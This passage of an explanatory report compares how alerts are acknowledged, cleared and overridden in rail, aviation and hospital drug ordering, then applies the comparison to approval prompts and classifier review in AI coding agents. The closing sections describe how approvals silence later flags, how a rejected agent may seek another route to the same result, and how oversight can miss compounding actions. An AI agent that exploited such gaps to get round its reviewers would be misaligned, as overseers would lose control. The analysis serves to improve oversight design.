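TPWS doesn't cover every signal, and it relies on working brakes and enough grip on the rails. Wet leaves can greatly lengthen the stopping distance. On older trains, the equipment can also stop detecting the trackside transmitters without alerting the driver. ORR is pressing operators to consider newer versions that monitor themselves, because the railway will need TPWS for much longer than planned. TPWS was meant to last only until 2009, and RSSB said in 2025 that installing its successor could take decades.

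A driver can also defeat TPWS after it has stopped the train. He must get the signaller's permission before moving on, but he can reset the equipment and leave without asking, which ORR calls "reset and go". This need not be deliberate. In one of the situations that McLeod and colleagues describe, a driver passes a red signal and TPWS stops the train, but he doesn't notice the TPWS light. He assumes that AWS has applied the brakes for no good reason, so he resets the equipment and drives on towards the danger.

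RSSB's *Retrofitting In-Cab TPWS* describes a model of this risk for each operator and fleet, which RSSB built in 2008 and last updated in 2018. The newer cab equipment gives a separate visible and audible alert when the train has passed a red signal, so it is harder for the driver to mistake why the train braked. The driver must still call the signaller, who can see from the control panel whether another train is in the way.

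## Aircraft flight decks: what can be cancelled depends on severity

When equipment fails on an airliner, the pilots usually get a light, a sound and, on most modern types, a line of text naming the fault. Pressing the light acknowledges the alert, which turns off the light and most sounds but leaves the text. On many aircraft the pilots can then clear the text too, even though the fault remains, and recall it later. How much they can clear depends partly on how urgent the alert is.

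### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The US certification rule for these alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, dates from 1977, when flight decks relied on separate coloured lights. The FAA rewrote it because newer systems that combine sound, text and vibration are better at alerting pilots and helping them decide what to do. The current version (FAA, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, 2022) took effect in January 2011 and has three alert levels. The sounds in the table are from the Airbus A320, as listed in *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017), a NASA report on five types of airliner.

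| Level | What the pilots must do | Colour | Sound on an A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and respond at once | Red | A chime that keeps repeating |
| Caution | Notice at once and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | A single chime |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond afterwards | Any except red or green | None |

Warnings and cautions must get the pilots' attention through at least two senses. The pilots must be able to acknowledge and "suppress" these signals each time they occur, unless the signals have to be continuous. Suppressing them stops only the light and sound, whereas a controller who suppresses a conflict alert loses the whole alert.

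The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, explains which sounds should be continuous. Pilots shouldn't be able to cancel a stall warning while the aircraft is stalling, unless the noise stops them from responding. They need to know from moment to moment whether the recovery is working. They can cancel a fire bell, because after the first few rings they know about the fire and have a checklist to work through. Both are warnings, so whether pilots can cancel a sound depends on whether it helps them while they deal with the problem, as well as on severity.

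On the CRJ700, a regional jet that Berman and colleagues examined, pressing the master warning light silences the spoken "cabin pressure" warning but not the stall warning. It also resets the light so that it can signal the next failure. The FAA wants silenced sounds to rearm automatically too. If a manufacturer makes pilots rearm them manually, a clear indication in front of the pilots must show that the sounds are off.

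### When the alert itself is faulty

A broken sensor can set off an alert that keeps returning even though nothing else is wrong. The FAA requires a way to suppress the alert's light or sound if it interferes with flying the aircraft safely, but pilots must not be able to do this by accident or "by habitual reflexive action". The flight deck must also show unmistakably that the alert is suppressed. Pulling a circuit breaker, which cuts power to the equipment, is not acceptable as the main method.

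Ordinary acknowledgement has no such protection against habit. The FAA lets pilots acknowledge an alert by reaching forward and pressing a lit switch, much as a British train driver presses a button to cancel the AWS horn. A pilot who presses the switch without thinking still has the alert's text on the screen. The rule makes suppression harder because suppressing a faulty alert could also silence a later, genuine one.

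A system can also prevent an alert from appearing, which the FAA calls inhibiting it. Berman and colleagues give the example of an air conditioning caution, which the system inhibits once the aircraft passes 80 knots on take-off because it might distract the pilots. Pilots can inhibit some alerts themselves, for instance when they plan to land with an unusual flap setting that would set off a ground proximity warning. The FAA wants the flight deck to show a manual inhibition for as long as it lasts.

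### Taking the text off the screen

The FAA lets pilots clear a message whose fault remains because doing so removes a distraction and makes the next message easier to spot. Pilots should be able to recall any such message they can clear. They must also have a way to know that messages are hidden, either from a sign on the display or through their normal procedures, such as pressing "recall" before every descent. The system must remove the message automatically once the fault ends.

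Clearing a message on a flight deck therefore does less than in software where "clear" deletes the alert, because the system still monitors the fault and stores the message. But where the only safeguard is a procedure, a relief pilot won't learn of a cleared fault until somebody presses "recall". The CRJ700 gives pilots a visible reminder by showing the word "MSGS" in place of a list of cautions they have hidden.

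Boeing's engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS) shows up to 11 messages at a time on the 747-400, with the most urgent at the top, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. White memos, which report normal conditions, form a fourth level below the advisories. Boeing's cancel switch removes cautions and advisories from the list but leaves warnings in place. The recall function restores any cancelled message whose fault still exists. Berman and colleagues omit the cancel switch from their short account of the 777 and write that every message stays until its cause is resolved, which is true of cautions and advisories only if nobody cancels them.

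Airbus's electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) lists the checklist steps under the name of the fault and removes each step when the pilots complete it or the condition that prompted it ends. The "clear" button removes both cautions and warnings, according to documentation from FlyByWire Simulations, a project that recreates Airbus aircraft for flight simulators. So an Airbus pilot can clear a red warning that a Boeing pilot would have to leave on the screen.

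When pilots clear the message, ECAM shows a status page listing the consequences for the rest of the flight. According to KLM UK Training, these include an instruction to land as soon as possible, limits on speed and altitude, and procedures the pilots can postpone. If there is nothing to list, ECAM goes straight to its ordinary reminders. A steady alarm symbol in a process plant does not show the consequences of a fault.

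Crew procedure slows clearing. In SmartCockpit's *A340 ECAM Philosophy*, training material for a larger Airbus, the pilot who isn't flying reads the status page aloud, asks whether to clear it, and waits for the flying pilot to confirm before clearing it and announcing that the ECAM actions are complete. Airbus also tells the flying pilot to call "stop ECAM" before the status review, which leaves time to consider resetting a system. A pilot who cleared the page from habit would have to skip a spoken exchange with the other pilot.

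Very light aircraft can build the distinction into their software. On the Eclipse 500, a small business jet, when the pilot acknowledges a message that has a checklist, the checklist appears. If the pilot finishes it and the fault remains, the message moves from the main display to a "recall bin", according to ManualsLib's *Eclipse 500 System Manual*. An advisory with no checklist or system diagram moves there as soon as the pilot acknowledges it.

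### A hydraulic failure on both displays

Loss of pressure in one hydraulic system is a caution on both the Boeing 777 and the Airbus A320. The table shows what happens to the caution message if the pilots can't restore the pressure.

| Stage | Boeing 777, EICAS | Airbus A320, ECAM |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure drops | Master caution light and sound; an amber message joins the top of the cautions | Master caution light and single chime; an amber title with checklist steps below it, and a diagram of the hydraulic system on the lower screen |
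| A pilot acknowledges by pressing the light | The light goes out; the message stays | The light goes out; the title and steps stay |
| The pilots do the checklist | They call it up on another screen, where completed steps turn green | Completed steps disappear |
| A pilot clears the message | The message disappears | The message disappears, and the status page lists the lost equipment and any limits on the flight |
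| A pilot presses "recall" | The message returns | The message returns |

If the pressure had come back before anyone pressed "recall", neither message would reappear. The A320 would show "NORMAL" for three seconds if there were no other messages to recall, according to AviationHunt's *A320 ECAM Control Panel*.

Unlike a shelved alarm, a cleared message does not come back after a set time in either design. If the failure leads to another, such as the loss of a second hydraulic system, the new fault sets off its own alert. If the first failure continues, the pilots have to remember it, check the status page or press "recall".

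### Cancelling an alert for the rest of the flight

Airbus aircraft also have an emergency cancel button. According to FlyByWire Simulations, the A320's button silences a warning but cancels a caution for the rest of the flight. FlyByWire Simulations also says that on the A380, if the fault goes away and then returns, the sound of a warning comes back but a cancelled caution does not. To restore the caution, the pilot has to hold the "recall" button for more than three seconds.

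This suits a caution that keeps returning for no good reason. *Airbus A319-111, G-EZIU, 6 February 2007* describes a flight from Barcelona to Liverpool on which numerous cautions sounded, some repeatedly until the aircraft landed. The pilots concluded that the cautions were probably false, but declared an emergency and diverted to London Stansted. Investigators thought the most likely cause was an intermittent fault in a display computer, but they confirmed no fault that could explain the symptoms.

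Pilots who cancel a caution they believe is false may miss a real failure later. If they cancel a false caution in the first hour of a ten-hour flight and the same equipment fails in the eighth, no chime will sound. The A320's status page lists cancelled cautions in white, according to FlyByWire Simulations' *ECAM STS page*, but the pilots have to open the page to see them. Even then, they can't tell from a line that has been there for seven hours that the fault has become real.

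### A battery message with the wrong priority

Linking pilots' options to severity works only if the manufacturer has ranked the alert correctly. On 7 January 2008, an Australian 747-400 with 365 people on board was descending towards Bangkok when three of its four main electrical supplies failed within about six minutes. Engineers later found water on electrical equipment beneath a galley. According to ATSB, the first officer's displays went blank and EICAS filled with three to five pages of messages. The pilots started several checklists but gave up because the messages kept scrolling and needed their continuous attention.

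Two of the messages reported that the aircraft's batteries were discharging. EICAS ranked them as advisories, the second lowest of its four levels. The pilots' handbook gave no action for them and no indication of how long the batteries would last. The messages had no timestamps, so a pilot who found them on a later page couldn't tell from the display how long the batteries had been discharging. The aircraft landed safely at 09:07, 15 minutes after the last of these failures. When the crew shut down the fourth engine at the terminal, all the internal lighting failed.

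ATSB's *Battery discharge message priority design* concluded that the priority of battery discharge messages did not accurately reflect the risk. Correcting it would have required a significant redesign of EICAS, so ATSB instead reminded airlines and crews that a discharging battery may need immediate action, even though batteries also discharge routinely.

The pilots saw the battery messages, and the ATSB's history of the flight doesn't mention anyone cancelling them. But because the messages were advisories, the cancel switch could have removed them along with trivial ones. Their proper rank depended on what else had failed, because a discharging battery matters far more when most of the electrical supply has gone than when the generators are working. The FAA allows a manufacturer to raise an alert's level according to the phase of flight or the state of the aircraft, so the same message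 could become a caution or a warning when the generators fail.

### Passing an unacknowledged alert to the ground

Pilots can also misunderstand an alert that has the right priority. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Larnaca, Cyprus, without pressurising properly. A horn warned of the thin air in the cabin, but it sounded identical to the horn for a wrong take-off setting, and Aviation Safety Network says the crew possibly took it for a false take-off warning. The captain radioed the airline about a take-off warning and a cooling problem. The pilots then lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. The official investigation listed the crew's failure to identify the warnings as one of the direct causes. In later guidance, the FAA asks for a visual or tactile signal to show which meaning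 applies whenever one sound has several.

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a ground station that NASA researchers have tried, where one operator follows up to 30 aircraft on a list. If a pilot fails to acknowledge an alert on the flight deck, the operator gets an alert about that aircraft. Ground alerts are red, amber or green, matching the pilots' three levels, and show whether the operator must act or someone else, such as the pilot, is responsible. After helping with a diversion, the operator can leave the aircraft at red or amber, or lower it to green and keep it on the list.

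The system therefore passes unacknowledged alerts from the flight deck to someone else, and dealing with a problem lowers the aircraft's priority without clearing it. Brandt and colleagues didn't test either feature separately. Four dispatchers and two pilots each worked two 50-minute sessions, one with extra tools such as electronic checklists and explanations of the recommended airports, and one without. All six preferred the extra tools, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show whether passing on unacknowledged alerts prevents accidents or how long the system should wait before doing so.

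The rule would also miss a pilot who acknowledges an alert but misunderstands it. On the Helios flight, the captain was discussing cooling fans with an engineer on the ground. A ground display identifying the cabin altitude warning might have helped the engineer, but if the pilots had acknowledged the alert, this rule alone wouldn't have sent it to him. Alerts that sounded after the pilots lost consciousness would have reached the ground, since nobody was left to acknowledge them. By then a ground operator could have done little, because NASA's station displays the aircraft's controls but doesn't let the operator move them.

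## Hospital drug orders: overriding a warning about a proposed action

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer that checks each order as they enter it. The computer shows a warning if the dose is too high, the patient is allergic to the drug, or the drug interacts badly with another medicine. The doctor can change the order or *override* the warning, which means placing the order anyway. The order then goes to a pharmacist and later to the nurse who gives the drug.

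Drug-order warnings are the closest match in the older industries to a flagged AI action. A tank alarm reports a condition that a sensor can check again, but a drug warning concerns a proposed action, and a person decides whether it goes ahead. Once the patient has swallowed the pills, no later reading can switch the warning off, and the same is true of the invoice that the accounts agent has already paid.

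The comparison isn't exact. The doctor who gets the warning usually wrote the order herself, while the reviewer in the accounts department is checking somebody else's work, which makes her more like the pharmacist. Several people also handle a drug order before anyone acts on it, so the warning could still be useful to others after the doctor has responded to it.

### What an override records

Many ordering systems ask doctors to give a reason for overriding a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, lists the most common reasons, including "patients tolerated before" for allergy warnings, "will monitor as recommended" for drug interaction warnings, and "benefit outweighs risk" for dose warnings.

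A doctor who overrides a drug warning because the patient has tolerated the drug before is calling the warning a nuisance alert, and the system can reasonably clear it. A doctor who answers "will monitor" accepts that the danger is real and promises to watch for it, much as US air traffic controllers do when they suppress a conflict alert. The drug goes out at once, but the monitoring depends on somebody remembering to do it, so there is a case for keeping that warning in view until somebody has.

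The reason a clinician enters for an override may also mean very little. An eye doctor quoted by EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, always enters "Benefit outweighs risk" for one recurring warning because the software requires a justification. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overrides in primary care, found that clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" in 44 per cent of cases and "other" in 20 per cent. They wrote their own explanation in only 18 cases, and in six of those they wrote that another health professional had recommended the drug.

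### The overdose at the University of California, San Francisco

In 2013, Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took the antibiotic Septra and should have had one pill. The hospital gave him 39, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, interviewed the people involved and centred his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case.

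According to Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a pharmacist had asked the physician to correct her order to 160 mg, the amount in one pill. The physician typed 160, but the error arose because the system kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram. The result was an order for 38½ pills, or 6,160 mg, which implies that the boy weighed 38.5 kg. EyeWorld attributes the wrong unit to the pharmacist's entry and adds that the system defaulted to this unit for children under 40 kg.

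| Step | What happened | Was there any sign of an earlier warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | She signed the order, got an overdose alert and clicked out of it | This was the first warning |
| Pharmacist | The order arrived with a physician's signature, and the pharmacist passed over an alert and processed it | Apparently not, and no reason for the physician's override |
| Robot | It packed the pills | It had only the order |
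| Nurse | She thought the dose was odd and scanned a pill, and the system confirmed 39 | Apparently not, and no reason for either override |

According to Wachter, quoted in EyeWorld, the physician had a long list of tasks and took the alert for another unimportant one. Her colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety website. The system also did little to make this alert stand out. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one.

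The order then reached the pharmacy "signed and validated by a licensed physician", in Wachter's words. The physician had dismissed the alert without considering the dose, but her signature looked the same as if she had checked it. With the alert gone, the pharmacist apparently could not tell the difference. A robot filled the order, and Wachter pointed out that a person counting the pills might have questioned the number.

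The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was working on an unfamiliar ward and had previously given Septra only as a liquid or through a drip. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first pill, which confirmed that the order was for 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. Some hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

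The scan only compared the pill with the order, which was wrong, so it was not the independent check it appeared to be. The Association of Health Care Journalists writes that the nurse ignored alerts as well, but the more detailed accounts mention no alert at her stage. Wachter told WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that the barcode's confirmation "was enough for her to go ahead".

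### If the nurse had seen the warning

If the physician's alert had stayed with the order, Levitt would probably have asked a colleague about the dose, though nobody can know for certain. Suppose a grey line had appeared when she scanned the pill: "39 times the intended dose for this drug. Physician dismissed the alert and gave no reason." She already doubted the dose and was deciding whether to interrupt a busy colleague. The line would have given her a specific reason to do so and made her theory about a research programme less plausible.

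How much a line about the override would have helped the nurse depends on its wording. If it read only "dose alert overridden", she would have learned much less than from a line that included the usual dose, which the system would have needed to know. If the software had required a justification and the physician had picked "benefit outweighs risk", the line might even have reassured her.

The number of other orders with such a line also matters. Wachter told WHYY that physicians get 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, which is at least 1,000 a day if the figure is for his whole hospital. If doctors overrode most alerts and every override produced a grey line, nurses would soon stop reading the lines. AHRQ PSNet suggests ranking alerts by severity and letting only the severe ones interrupt people. Hospitals could use the same ranking to choose which overridden warnings to show the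 nurse.

The timing of a warning also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. A dose warning would therefore be more useful to a nurse when she scans the pill than when she opens the record.

A second warning can also fail. At DeKalb Medical, a doctor ordered 100 mg of the blood pressure drug amlodipine, repeating an error that another physician had made in the patient's file. According to PSQH's *Case study*, the system alerted the pharmacist to the unsafe dose, but the pharmacist missed the error and the patient died. The pharmacy director told inspectors that pharmacists may override a warning by mistake because they get so many false ones.

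AHRQ PSNet describes a patient who was prescribed 500 mg of the epilepsy drug phenytoin three times a day. A junior doctor overrode the dose alert, and the hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode another. An outside pharmacy then supplied the drug without questioning the dose. The patient recovered from the poisoning, and the hospital changed the default on its order form from three times a day to once a day.

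In these cases, several people could have stopped the order, but their checks were not independent. Each person after the first received an order that somebody qualified had already accepted, which made it look safer than it was. A note that a colleague had overridden a warning would at least make clear that the order had raised a question, though it wouldn't help a pharmacist who no longer reads warnings.

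### Making an override harder

Some systems involve a second person before the order can go ahead. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where a physician who wants to prescribe two drugs that patients should not take together must get a password from the pharmacist. The pharmacist learns of the warning and can ask for the reason while the physician can still change the order.

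Some physicians at this hospital clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning and then found that they had cancelled the order. Others cancelled the order on purpose, thought about it, and then ordered the same two drugs again with a password. The extra step gave them time to reconsider, but it would be too slow for thousands of minor warnings.

Another method is to make the prescriber type an extreme dose twice. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a children's ordering system whose designers chose this over asking for a reason. They had in mind a doctor who has a good reason to exceed the normal range but mistypes the dose. Typing the dose again may reveal the mistake, whereas she could explain why she wanted a high dose without noticing that she had entered the wrong one.

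Having to retype the dose might not have prevented the San Francisco overdose. The physician meant to type 160 and would probably have typed it again, because the mistake was in the unit. If the system had made her type the total of 6,160 mg, she would have had a much better chance of noticing the error. A confirmation step works best when it makes the person confirm what will actually happen to the patient.

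### Which overrides were mistakes

Clinicians override most drug interaction warnings, according to the opening of the meta-analysis *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024). In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research that found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent for medication and other alerts. US air traffic controllers also left many conflict alerts without a recorded response.

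A high override rate doesn't show how many overrides were wrong. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 158 of the 496 overrides (32 per cent) were inappropriate because the drug combination put the patient at risk or made a drug less effective. The most common danger was a sharp fall in blood pressure. Sixty per cent of the clinicians inappropriately overrode three or more warnings.

If software cleared all 496 of those warnings on override, it would be right in about two-thirds of cases. In the rest, it would remove a useful warning, and the pharmacist or nurse might be the only person left who could catch the error. The study assessed the risk of each combination, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

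A log of doctors' first responses can also be misleading because some doctors who appear to follow a warning override it later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, which looked at 20 frequently overridden warnings, found that many physicians withdrew an order and later placed it again. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

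### The effect of repeating a warning

A hospital could respond to mistaken overrides by showing the same warning again. Ancker and colleagues studied the effects of repeated alerts, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For the typical clinician, 26 per cent of reminders and 32 per cent of drug warnings were repeats.

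Clinicians were 10 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each increase of five percentage points in the share of their reminders that were repeats. These falls compound, so if a clinician with 15 per cent repeats accepts 20 of every 100 reminders, a similar clinician with 35 per cent repeats would accept about 13 under the model. Each additional reminder per visit was also associated with a 30 per cent fall in acceptance.

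The estimate for drug warnings was of a similar size but could have been due to chance. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of drug warnings overall, so the rate had little room to fall. What they did with repeats is more informative:

| | Repeats overridden after the clinician overrode the first alert | Repeats overridden after the clinician accepted the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 87.9% | 51.9% |
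| Drug warnings | 99.9% | 58.4% |

After a clinician had overridden a drug warning, showing it again changed the outcome about one time in a thousand. That is a strong argument against repeating the same pop-up when nothing has changed. But the figures don't show whether those changes prevented serious harm, or how many of the other overrides were mistakes.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that repeats caused clinicians to accept fewer reminders. Clinicians who often see the same patients will get more repeats and may differ in other ways. The researchers adjusted for how many other illnesses patients had, but they had no information on time pressure or interruptions. They also didn't check which overrides were appropriate, so cutting repeats might raise the acceptance rate without making patients safer.

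Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians grew tired of an alert over time. They followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because many patients had by then had the vaccine elsewhere. But they also cite an earlier trial in which clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

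If the main problem with a repeated warning is that it contains no new information, changing its colour or wording won't help much, but showing it to somebody else might. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, although both groups rarely did.

The repeated warnings in this study also interrupted clinicians' work, which a grey line beside an order doesn't do. The findings therefore count against restoring an overridden warning to full strength, but they provide little evidence about continuing to display it in a weaker form.

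### Stopping the repeats

No published trial seems to have tested the effect of no longer repeating a warning after a clinician overrides it for the same patient. The closest evidence comes from a study at a children's hospital, which Ancker and colleagues also cite. After the hospital removed irrelevant drug interaction alerts, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93 to 86 per cent. But the hospital removed those alerts for everyone, regardless of what any clinician had decided about a particular patient.

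There would be many repeats to stop. The hospital with the password system recorded 1,449 alerts in a year. When the researchers counted repeated attempts on the same day only once, the total fell to 531. When they also merged alerts from a patient's later visits, 170 combinations of physician, patient and drug pair remained. Each combination had set off between eight and nine alerts on average.

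But a mistaken override would then silence the warning permanently. If the physician in San Francisco had dismissed the alert for one dose and the system had stopped repeating it, a second order for 39 pills would have gone through without a warning.

It would be safer to stop a warning based on evidence about the patient than on a doctor's click. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* takes this approach to allergies. If a patient recorded as allergic to penicillin has since taken it without a reaction, the record is probably wrong and the system can reasonably stop the warning. For other warnings, the system could withhold the warning after an override until the dose goes up, a new drug is added or a blood test shows that the patient's kidneys are getting worse. AHRQ PSNet already recommends using kidney tests to decide which patients' orders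 should set off a warning about drugs that can damage the kidneys.

According to AHRQ PSNet, software companies have been reluctant to remove alerts because they might be held liable if a patient was harmed without a warning. This gives them a reason to keep repeated alerts. US air traffic controllers have a similar reason for leaving nuisance alerts on.

### Bedside monitors

A bedside monitor tracks a continuing condition, such as a patient's heart rate, so it can keep checking after a nurse has responded. Under IEC 60601-1-8, the IEC's hospital alarm standard, acknowledgement stops only the sound of alarms already active. The standard also has broader ways of quietening a monitor. A *paused* state suppresses the sound, or the whole alarm, for a limited time, while an *off* state lasts until somebody ends it. Because staff may forget that they have turned an alarm off, the standard provides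 for a reminder signal, which repeats at intervals to show that alarms are off without indicating any particular problem. Staff hear these reminders amid a great deal of other noise. AHRQ PSNet cites a study in which the monitors for 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, and a newspaper investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to monitor alarms.

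## AI agents: what happens after a person approves a flagged action

The software around many AI agents pauses before certain actions, shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for an answer. If the user approves, the action goes ahead, as a drug order does when a doctor overrides a warning. The best-documented examples are coding agents, which write and test programs on the user's computer and can change or delete files there. In the three products described below, approving an action clears its flag, and some of the answers the user can choose also suppress later flags of the same kind.

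### What each answer does

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks to run a project's tests with the command "npm test". The user sees the command, a description ("Run the test suite") and four answers: a plain "Yes", a "Yes" that also stops further prompts for commands starting with "npm test", a "Yes" that also switches the session to auto mode, and "No".

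Answering "Yes" clears one flag, so the command runs but the next request to run the tests brings up a new prompt. Answering "don't ask again" suppresses flags for every variation on "npm test", and Claude Code saves that answer permanently for the project. For file changes, the equivalent answer lasts only until the session ends. "Switch to auto mode" has the broadest effect, because software then does most of the reviewing.

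Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers similar choices. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve "that type of action" for the session. Codex documentation on Mintlify, which is not OpenAI's site, describes the session approval as covering "identical operations", which sounds much narrower. It also lists an option that saves a permanent rule for similar commands. A user who had read only one description could easily misjudge how many later prompts the session approval would skip.

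The data company Snowflake defines the class of approved actions by tool. In its *Permission modes*, "Always allow" means the agent never again asks before using the approved tool on that machine. One tool runs terminal commands, so a user who chooses "Always allow" for a harmless command may also suppress the prompt for a harmful one.

| Answer | Claude Code | Codex | Snowflake | Effect on flags |
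|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve once | "Yes" | Approve the action once | "Allow once" | Clears one |
| Approve for the session | Offered for changes to files | Approve that type of action | "Allow for session", for one tool in one chat | Clears one and suppresses a class until the session or chat ends |
| Always allow | "Yes, and don't ask again", for commands | Accept and add to policy | "Always allow", for one tool on one machine | Clears one and suppresses a class with no time limit |
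| Reject | "No" | Decline, or cancel the whole turn | "Reject" | Clears one and stops the action |
| Modify | "No", with a comment | | | Clears one; the agent carries on with the comment as guidance |

Approving an action for the session is much like shelving an alarm, except that the prompts don't return after a set time. They stay off until the session ends, even if it runs all day.

Rejecting an action often stops only that attempt. Codex and Snowflake's agent may each then try something else. The next request could be another way to get the same result, and the reviewer has to recognise that.

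Anthropic limits how much a user can suppress by accident. Claude Code offers the wider answers only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. When a command combines several others, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. A company can also write an "ask" rule, which prompts the user every time, even if the user has saved a more specific rule allowing the same action. A company using such an agent in its accounts department could write one for every change to a payment limit. Boeing's cancel switch similarly removes cautions but leaves warnings on the screen.

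### Approving with a condition

Some reviewers want to approve an action conditionally, such as "yes, but put the limit back on Friday". Claude Code lets users attach a comment to "Yes" or "No". After "No", the agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. If the user chooses "Yes", Claude Code passes on the comment only after running the action, so "yes, but only up to £45,000" would arrive when the limit was already £50,000. A reviewer who wants to change the action has to reject it and explain why.

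A comment about Friday would reach the agent in time, but only as an instruction. The flag would already be gone, so nothing on the reviewer's screen would remind her to check that the agent had followed the instruction. US air traffic controllers face the same problem when they suppress a conflict alert on a promise to act.

In an earlier version of Claude Code, users could also approve more than they intended with a key press. If a user pressed Shift and Tab while typing a comment on a prompt about files, Claude Code discarded the comment and approved the action for the rest of the session. A user who had started to write a reservation could therefore have suppressed every later prompt of that kind. Anthropic has since changed this, and the same keys now close the comment field without answering the prompt.

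### What stays on display

As the companies describe them, none of these answers lowers a flag's priority. Once someone approves an action, no greyed-out warning remains for the reviewer or a colleague to return to. The session's transcript still includes the action, but mixed in with everything else the agent did.

Claude Code keeps a list of suppressed prompts. Users can open a screen that shows every saved rule and the file it comes from, much as a process plant must list its shelved alarms. But a plant's maintenance staff must record why they took an alarm out of service. Claude Code users can't add a comment when they answer a prompt in a way that saves a rule, so a colleague who finds the rule later can see what it allows but not why somebody allowed it.

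In auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions before they run. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and the action goes on a "Recently denied" list, where she can retry it with her own approval. The list helps a user whose work has stalled, but not one who wants to review the actions that went ahead, which pose most of the danger.

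Claude Code's closest equivalent to a re-alert is its check on network connections. If the classifier allows a connection to a particular computer, Claude Code reuses that decision until new content enters the conversation and then checks the connection again, much as a snoozed conflict alert would return when two aircraft got closer. But it is rechecking the classifier's decision, not a person's approval. If a person chooses "don't ask again" for a command, that rule stays in force until somebody removes it, though auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on.

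### When software does the reviewing

For many users, most flags never reach a person. New sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans now normally start in auto mode, while Enterprise sessions start with manual prompts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a comparable option for Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent replaces manual approval when the main agent asks to go beyond its normal limits.

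In auto mode, a classifier in Claude Code blocks actions such as mass deletion of stored data or the destruction of files that existed before the session. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. This is a sensible way to involve a person when something is going wrong, but the user may mistake the prompt for a routine request and not realize that it follows repeated blocks, or that approving it also returns the reviewing to the classifier.

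Users can also set their own conditions in conversation. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until she lifts the restriction in a later message. The agent's own judgement that she has finished reviewing doesn't count, so in effect the restriction latches and only a person can reset it. The latch isn't fully reliable, because Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the message containing the restriction. Anthropic recommends a formal rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

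### Why an approval isn't the end of the matter

Acknowledging a tank alarm doesn't change the level in the tank, but approving an agent's flagged action allows it to proceed. In one sense the flag has then served its purpose, which was to get a decision from the reviewer. But the action may still turn out to be wrong, and the agent has already moved on to the next step.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. According to the report, early errors compound over every later step in long tasks where nobody can check each step against a right answer. An approval near the start can therefore affect much later work that nobody reviews separately.

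Steps that look harmless can also add up to harm. In an invented example, the accounts agent asks for approval twice in the morning and once that afternoon.

| Request | Why it looks acceptable on its own | What the earlier flags would add |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the supplier's limit from £10,000 to £50,000 | A letter says that a large order is on its way | Nothing yet |
| Change the supplier's bank account | The same letter gives new details | The limit went up an hour ago |
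| Pay an invoice for £42,000 | The amount is within the limit and the account matches the records | The limit and the account both changed today |

If the letter came from a fraudster, the third request is the last chance to stop the payment. If each approval has cleared its flag, the reviewer sees an ordinary payment to a known supplier, and a colleague who took over at lunchtime would have even less reason to doubt it. The earlier flags still matter, even though the reviewer answered each one reasonably, because their value comes from being seen together.

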